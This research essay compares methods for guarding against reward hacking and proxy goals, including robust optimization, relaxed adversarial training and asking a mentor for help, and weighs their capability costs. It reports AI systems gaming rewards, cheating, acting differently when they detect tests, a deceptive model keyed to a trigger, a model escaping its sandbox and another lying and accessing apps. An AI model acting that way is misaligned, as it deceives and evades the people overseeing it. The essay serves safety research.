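In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the reward itself as uncertain. The agent trains on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the hidden true reward. The reference policy is an existing policy whose behaviour is acceptable, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means that training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

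Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, introduced this definition and assumed that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r in the situations the reference policy visits. Liu and colleagues let an adversary choose any reward that has this correlation, with a fixed mean and standard deviation:

max over π of [ min over R with correlation r of V(π, R) ]

V(π, R) is the policy's average return under reward R. The solution follows from a short argument, if both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy:

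1. Any reward the adversary may choose equals r times the proxy reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part, which is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. The adversary makes the unknown part lowest in the situations that the new policy visits more often than the reference policy does.
3. Let D² be the chi-squared distance between what the two policies visit and do, and let A be the new policy's average proxy reward. Some of the shift in behaviour simply follows the proxy, and the unknown part can't exploit it. This leaves D² − A², and the most harm the adversary can do is the square root of that.

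The robust policy therefore maximizes:

r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − A²)

The first term is the part of the proxy reward that the designer can trust. The second penalizes departures from the reference policy's behaviour that the proxy does not account for. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward is √(1 − r²)/r, which grows quickly as r falls.

Suppose a new policy raises the average proxy reward by one standard deviation (A = 1) and D² is 2, so the last square root is 1:

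| r | Penalty weight, √(1 − r²)/r | Worst-case change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | +0.46 |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | −0.37 |
| 0.3 | 3.18 | −0.65 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | −0.89 |

Copying the reference policy always gives a change of zero. If these two policies were the only choices, the robust choice would be to copy it whenever r is below about 0.71. At r = 0.5, copying it gives up an improvement of 0.5 if the unknown part turns out to be harmless. When the proxy is weak, robustness can therefore leave a system about as capable as its reference policy.

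ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), the method from *Correlated Proxies*, relies on the proxy more than the robust method does. In the same units, it maximizes A − √(1 − r²) × D. Its penalty weight never exceeds 1, and at r = 0.3 it is 0.95, compared with 3.18 in the robust method.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

A correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour doesn't limit what the true reward could be in situations that policy never reaches. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy's true return exceeds the reference policy's by at least the value of their formula, but only for policies that never do anything the reference policy never does.

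In theory, a policy that breaks this rule has an infinite D and would never be chosen. But both methods estimate D with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and this network can miss rare cases. In a traffic task, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the network classified as new. Training the network more thoroughly roughly halved this, and the robust policy spent no detectable time in such situations. In two other tasks, the network detected no new situations under any policy, but it may simply have missed them.

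This gap matters for proxy goals. Suppose the reference mouse has only run in mazes with the cheese in the corner. In those mazes, a reward for reaching the corner and a reward for reaching the cheese have a correlation of 1, so the penalty vanishes and the method treats the corner reward as fully accurate.

A designer could use a reference policy that explores more. In one experiment, the reference policy took 10% of its actions at random to leave room for improvement. But random actions usually make a reference policy worse, and a strong penalty would keep the trained policy close to that worse policy.

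### What the robust reward cost in five tasks

Liu and colleagues tested five tasks where the proxy reward was known to be flawed:

- Traffic rewards the speed of simulated vehicles, but the true reward depends on commute time.
- Pandemic leaves the political cost of restrictions out of the proxy.
- Glucose gives insulin to a simulated patient and scores the expected financial cost, while the true reward measures health risk.
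- Tomato rewards watering plants but adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- The language-model task uses a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward.

The worst-case figures below use the scale on which the reference policy always scores zero, and leave out situations that policy never visited:

| Task | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: robust | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: robust |
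|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

In Traffic, Tomato and the language-model task, the robust policy's improvement in true return over the reference policy was about 25%, 27% and 35% smaller than ORPO's. In Pandemic, ORPO hacked the reward and did worse than the reference policy, but the robust policy did not.

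The adversarial reward may not have caused the losses. Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with the more thoroughly trained network, and its true return fell to −799 in Traffic and 7.96 in Tomato, below the robust policy in both. A more accurate penalty for leaving the reference policy seems to have reduced the agent's performance with either formula. The comparison also favoured ORPO, because its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which a real developer would not have.

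The robust method looked better on average returns. In Traffic and Pandemic, Liu and colleagues scored each policy on 1,000 random weightings of the reward's features at each level of correlation. The robust policy had the highest average return and the lowest variation over a wide range of correlations. In Tomato, it had the highest average return over 20 randomly altered rewards.

The worst-case results are weaker than the gap from ORPO suggests. All five robust policies have a worst case below zero, so copying the reference policy would have scored better on the objective they were trained to maximize. Training evidently did not find the best robust policy. The theorem does not guarantee that any of the five improves on the reference policy, although all five did improve in true return.

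The true return also depended heavily on r. Of the nine values tested, seven in Traffic and six in Glucose gave a true return below the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case return, since the true reward would normally be hidden. In Glucose they chose 0.9, which gave a true return of −48,200, although 0.8 would have given −33,300.

The method did better when the adversary could choose only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This version's true return was −675 in Traffic, almost as good as ORPO's, and −9.9 in Pandemic, the best of any method. Its worst case over such rewards was above zero in both tasks, but fell below zero when the adversary could use features missing from the proxy. The designer therefore has to know what might be wrong, as with predefined groups of environments.

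Training the networks more thoroughly raised the running time from about 5 hours to 10 in Traffic and from 7 to 37 in Glucose, while the robust formula itself added almost no time.

### Taking the worst of several reward models

Another way to represent uncertainty about the reward is to train several reward models and optimize for the lowest of their scores. Suppose four out of five models score an answer 0.9 and the fifth scores it 0.2, while all five score a second answer 0.7. The first answer has the higher average, 0.76, but the second has the higher minimum, so this method favors the second. The adversary can choose only among five rewards, so this is usually less cautious than guarding against every reward with a given correlation. It also doesn't protect against errors that all the models share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

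In the language-model task, Liu and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble that averaged the scores of five models. The models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their random seeds, so they may have shared many errors. The ensemble reached a true return of 16.12, compared with 16.32 for the robust policy and 16.51 for ORPO. This is evidence about averaging similar models, and worst-case optimization over more varied ones could do better or worse.

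### Who judges what the system would do?

Some environments are too dangerous to run. A developer who wants to know whether a system would misuse control of a power grid can't test this by giving it a real one. One alternative is to train a second model to predict what the system would do, run a classifier on the prediction, and penalize the system when the predicted behavior is classified as pursuing the wrong goal.

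The protection therefore depends on the predictor. If the predictor leaves out signs of a wrong goal, training removes only the failures that show up in its predictions. Suppose a system would misbehave in 1,000 situations and the judge, meaning the predictor and classifier together, detects 950 of them. Successful training brings the measured failures to zero but leaves the 50 that the judge can't detect. The underlying problem is getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer directly, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

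Capability falls when the judge penalises harmless behaviour by mistake. The adversary searches for any behaviour the judge penalises, so it finds these mistakes too. Even a 1% rate of false alarms could fill training with such cases and teach the system to avoid useful actions.

The argument is weaker where people can run a harmless simulation. In the mazes, a program tracks where the mouse goes. Software tasks run on an isolated computer are similar, provided the system behaves there as it would in real use. Developers need a trustworthy predictor only for situations they can neither run safely nor simulate well.

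### Describing a situation instead of building it

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, starts from the related problem that an adversary may be unable to construct the inputs that would make a model misbehave. In an example he takes from Paul Christiano, a deceptive model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had managed to factor. An adversary that can't factor the number could never trigger the bad behaviour in training.

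Christiano's proposal was to relax the adversary's task. It only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input and weights it by how likely it is. The penalty is approximately:

max over descriptions of [ chance that the description fits a real situation × chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does ]

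A situation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and a 50% chance of unacceptable behaviour counts for 0.00005. One with a 1% chance of occurring and a 2% chance of unacceptable behaviour counts for 0.0002, four times as much. Weighting situations by the product of these two probabilities limits how much performance the system gives up to guard against unlikely ones.

The standard for passing is also lower than under minimax regret, because an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest.

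The difficulty moves to the overseer, which has to estimate how the model would behave in a situation the overseer can't show it. Hubinger's overseer is a stronger version of the model, helped by humans at least initially, and it needs tools for seeing how the model reaches its decisions. Hubinger concludes that the most critical condition is the existence of a competitive model that the overseer can verify is acceptable. If the overseer can verify only less capable models, the loss of capability is one of the drawbacks of the protection.

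### A model that recognizes artificial environments

A capable model might detect that a situation is artificial and behave well only in such situations. The adversary would then find nothing wrong, and training against it would use computation without changing how the model behaves in real use. Adversaries may make artificial situations easier to detect by choosing strange ones that rarely occur otherwise.

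Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models represent this distinction internally. In one model family, the representation was present before fine-tuning and grew stronger during it.

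Training can also increase this kind of reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Later alignment training did not reliably remove the model's reasoning about graders and oversight. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a task about falsifying logs, the reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but the model may have learned to stop mentioning the reasoning.

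A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic likewise found that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made misaligned actions more likely. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. These results come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

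Other results show little effect or the opposite one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another in which the compliance rates of only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% depending on whether the models seemed to be observed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, whether or not the description was correct.

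Anthropic judged that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Even if most current models behave consistently, ordinary rewards do not guarantee it. If every training episode is watched, a model that always complies earns the same reward as one that complies only when watched. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model certain goals and beliefs, then found that reinforcement learning widened the gap between its watched and unwatched behaviour. A comparison model without those traits did not behave this way in two of three environments, and in the third its behaviour seemed to come from following the policy.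 The risk therefore depends on the goals a model already has when adversarial training begins and on whether it can recognize a test.

One response is to make training environments more like real use and to measure the remaining gap, as Hsu and Arnesen do. An adversary could start from real tasks and change only a few details. This would make its environments harder to recognize but would also limit which failures the adversary could find.

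*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on a much wider range of decisions, including whether to escape human control, in many different contexts. These adversarial examples could be a small share of training, so the lost capability might also be small. The paper warns that such training could backfire if it conflicts with most of the system's other training. If a system learns to seek power in thousands of tasks and is then taught in a few to say that it never would, it may eventually conclude through reasoning that what it was taught in those few tasks was wrong.

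## When is protection against proxy goals worth the lost capability?

Worst-case training is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the ordinary performance lost and the extra computation used. A developer can measure both of these fairly well before deployment, but has to guess at most of the benefit because it depends on what happens afterwards. Methods that sacrifice less performance or use less computation can also protect against some proxy goals, so training against a full adversary needs to be better than those methods as well as ordinary training.

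### A break-even rule

The following rule is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a published result. It uses a scale on which doing an ordinary task perfectly is worth 1:

- s is the chance that the mix of environments shifts after deployment in a way that exposes the proxy goal.
- β is the share of proxy-distinguishing environments after the shift.
- C is the average loss in each of those environments if the system pursues the proxy goal.
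- L is the ordinary performance that worst-case training gives up.
- K is the value of the extra computation, averaged over every use of the system.

Suppose ordinary training would leave the system with the proxy goal and worst-case training would remove it completely. Worst-case training then pays when:

s × β × C > L + K

The cost of the extra computation per use (K) shrinks as people use the system more. For example, $1 million spread over a billion uses is a tenth of a cent per use. The capability lost per use (L) doesn't shrink, because every user gets the slightly worse system.

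Worst-case training may also remove only part of the harm. If it removes a fraction r, the left side becomes r × s × β × C. The table ignores K and gives the chance of a shift above which worst-case training pays:

| L | β | C | Break-even s if training removes all the harm | Half of it | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Never pays |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
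| 0.03 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

An L of 0.03 is a loss of 3 points, which is within the 1.4 to 4.1 points of average accuracy that the image and text classifiers described earlier lost when trained with group DRO. In the first row, a developer would need to expect a 30% chance of a harmful shift before accepting that loss. If a failure does a hundred times as much damage as a success does good, a 0.3% chance is enough.

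In the maze experiments, L was too small to see, so the extra computation was nearly the only drawback, and even a small chance of a shift could justify it. But r can be negative. In Keys and Chests, training against one adversary with poor regret estimates gave less protection than ordinary training, which isn't worthwhile at any value of s.

Two corrections make worst-case training less attractive. First, a system given ordinary training might have learned the right goal anyway. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected benefit halves. Second, the developer might notice the failure and fix it. If the system was due to run for a year but the developer withdraws it a week after the shift, the harm lasts for only about 1/52 of that year. Break-even s in the second row of the table would then rise from 0.03 to more than 1, so waiting and repairing the system would be better, provided that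 people can see the failure and undo it.

### Which inputs can a developer measure?

| Input | What a developer can know before deployment |
|---|---|
| L | Measurable, by testing both versions in ordinary environments |
| K | Measurable, from the computing bill and a longer run of ordinary training |
| r | Measurable only for proxy goals that somebody has thought to test |
| C | Partly measurable, since a simulator can show lost reward but not all the damage in the world |
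| β | Mostly a guess about how people will use the system |
| s | A guess, though records of past shifts may help |

Even L takes some care to measure. If both versions succeed about 90% of the time, testing each on 800 independent tasks gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for the difference between them, which is as large as the loss in the table.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose a developer estimates s × β × C at 0.01, but each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low. The true product could then be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.27, so the estimate can't settle whether protection is worth an L of 0.03. It is often more useful to measure L, calculate the break-even s for a few plausible values of β and C, and judge whether a shift could be that likely. If the answer is unclear, looking for a form of protection that loses less capability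 may be a better use of effort than refining the estimate.

### Adding known environments at a fixed share

A developer who suspects a particular proxy goal can make environments that expose it a fixed share of ordinary training. In the game and maze tasks described earlier, a share between 1% and 10% was enough. This method needs no search or regret estimate, so it avoids the adversary's extra training time.

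*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares choosing training examples to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network that has learned to recognize forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four, but may fail on one with two or six, so the most useful examples to add are at the edges of what the system already handles. One example the paper suggests for language models is a user who argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The details and length of the conversation should vary so that the model learns the decision rather than the setting.

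This method depends on guessing the proxy goal correctly. Suppose it loses 0.005 of ordinary performance and works only if the guess is right, while a full adversary loses 0.03 and always works. If the expected harm from a wrong guess is 0.05, this method is better whenever the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the expected harm is 5, the developer would have to be more than 99.5% sure. Targeted protection therefore makes sense for familiar failures with modest consequences, but becomes a poor substitute for a full adversary as the stakes rise.

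### Letting the agent ask for help

Another option is to leave training unchanged and have the system ask a supervisor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this as an alternative when no environment available before deployment can expose the proxy goal. An adversary limited to those environments cannot find one that does.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested letting an agent ask an expert for help in CoinRun. The agent had learned the proxy goal of running to the right. The expert was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. They put the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and let the expert choose the agent's move whenever the agent asked for help.

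At first, the agent asked the expert for help when its choice of action looked uncertain. All five ways of measuring this uncertainty improved its performance, even when it asked very rarely. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after running past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the expert could step in earlier. Trinh and colleagues also tried having the agent ask when a detector flagged unusual observations, which worked about as well as asking at random.

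They then trained two programs directly on the new levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than every other method, which shows how much room there was for improvement, although such training would rarely be possible in practice. The program that was given the game screen called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which was given only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, called the expert more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), mostly near ledges, where coins often were.

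Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. The agent could earn full reward in training by running right, so it had no need to learn what a coin was. This seriously limits asking for help as a remedy for proxy goals, because an agent can't flag a difference it doesn't perceive. Training with an adversary that moves the coin rewards the agent for perceiving it.

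Trinh and colleagues did not put a price on help, because the price varies so much between applications. A developer can compare the average cost of help per task with L. If help costs a fifth of a task's value and the agent asks for it in 5% of tasks, the cost is 0.01 per task, a third of the L in the table. If the agent asks in 30% of tasks, the cost is 0.06, twice L. Most of these requests would come in ordinary use, because Trinh and colleagues set the agent's threshold for asking from its behaviour in training. A threshold at the 5th percentile triggers a request on about 5% of ordinary steps.

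Having an agent ask for help is better than training it against a full adversary when requests take little time or effort, a competent supervisor is always available and the first mistake is recoverable. Running past a coin before asking is recoverable because the agent can go back, whereas deleting the only copy of a database is not.

### Giving the adversary only part of the training

A developer who can't guess the proxy goal can still limit the capability lost to the adversary's search, by letting the adversary control a fixed fraction of training and drawing the rest from the nominal distribution. As shown earlier, if the adversary controls 10% and returns lie between 0 and 1, a well-trained policy loses at most 0.10 in average return, and may lose much less.

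In the maze experiments, the adversaries chose all the mazes that the agent learned from, so we can't tell from those experiments how small a share would be enough. We can make a rough estimate from the results without an adversary. In the corner task, ordinary training worked once about 10% of mazes had the cheese outside the corner. An adversary that chose 10% of the training mazes could produce nearly the same mix by choosing only mazes like these. It would need about 20% if half its choices were mazes that were difficult for other reasons. In the dish task, 1% or 2% might be enough.

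Drawing only a tenth of training from the adversary could also reduce computation. If screening shrank in proportion, the extra play that PLR⊥ needs would fall from about 200% to 20%. But a smaller search finds fewer rare environments. At the lowest positive share tested in the corner task, it would find only one or two mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

The developer also gives up the theoretical guarantee. If an agent trains on the adversary's mazes only 10% of the time, the bound from Jiang and colleagues allows its worst-case regret to be up to 1.8 above the lowest possible value. Regret on this scale can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome.

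A limited adversary is better when behaving well in ordinary environments conflicts with behaving well in the worst case, or when the developer suspects that rewards are wrong in some unusual environments. A full adversary is better when one policy can do well everywhere, rewards are reliable and the dangerous environments are too rare for a small search to find. The mazes met all three conditions, which helps explain why the full adversary looked so good there.

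### Do irreversible harms need a different rule?

The break-even rule treats a disaster as a very large ordinary loss, and people who use it this way will probably set the numbers too low. Nobody can repair an irreversible harm, even if they detect it early, so the discount for early detection no longer applies. Every copy of a system has the same proxy goal, so failures may happen at the same time instead of averaging out. Small risks also add up over time, so a 1% chance of disaster with each new generation of models becomes about an 18% chance over 20 generations.

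A careful developer could include all of this in s and C, but the answer would then depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. If C is a million and the other inputs are those in the first row of the table, worst-case training is worth the lost capability once the chance of a harmful shift exceeds 3 in 10 million. A developer could not determine by testing whether a system's chance is above or below that threshold.

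Some people respond by asking for confidence in safety instead of good outcomes on average. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the main goal should be to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects gaining that knowledge to take many years and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

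The opposite worry is that very large values of C can justify almost any precaution, which is the most extreme form of the old charge of conservatism. If C is a million and β is 0.1, a shift with a one-in-a-million chance carries an expected harm of 0.1, so preventing it would be worth a tenth of the system's ordinary performance. Preventing ten unrelated shifts of this kind would justify giving up all of it.

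Competition is a second reason to limit caution. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down but calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrates this reasoning with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

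The same numbers apply to a smaller sacrifice. Suppose a safer training method raises Anthropic's chance from 80% to 84% but makes its models less capable, so that a rival may take the lead. The method is worth using if the chance that it loses Anthropic the lead is below 4/24, or about 17%. Losing a few points of performance seems much less likely to lose Anthropic the lead than stopping completely, so the argument about losing the lead is weaker against adversarial training than against a pause.

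The two sides agree more about competition than they first appear to. Lifland would resume development if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, but would go as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a short delay can improve safety.

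A sensible compromise is to have the adversary choose only training environments where the system could do something irreversible, and to accept ordinary mistakes elsewhere. Developers can often list irreversible actions, such as deleting backups or releasing a pathogen, without knowing which proxy goal a system has learned. This approach would not cover harms that build up from many harmless-looking steps, but it would limit the capability lost by excluding most ordinary tasks from adversarial training.

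Lost capability can even be an advantage if protection fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that making a system more capable without correcting its goal may lead to worse outcomes, because the system can pursue the wrong goal more effectively. C is therefore likely to rise as systems improve, so an L that looks too high for today's model may be worth accepting for its successor.

### What developers have been willing to give up

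Leading AI companies have recently shown that they will accept some delay for safety. Anthropic postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and weight security. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

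The loss of capability may be much smaller than six weeks suggests. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the resulting median delay in dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The same model predicts that keeping to this wait as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

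Some observers doubt that these are real sacrifices. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would spend the time on later stages of development. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

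OpenAI has given up time and at least one finished product for safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. People had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

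These examples are better evidence that companies are willing to delay a model than that they are willing to sell a permanently weaker one. If rival models improve by two points a month on some test, a six-week delay leaves a company about three points behind, equivalent to an L of 0.03. A company that accepts the delay should in principle accept the lower score too, but customers can see the lower score every time they compare models, while a delay ends when the model comes out.

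OpenAI also says that its September pause in training and evaluating its strongest model put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026). OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman disclosed this in their essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. Altman had earlier discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. If every leading company had to meet the same standard for removing proxy goals, each would still lose some performance but would be much less likely to fall behind a less careful rival.
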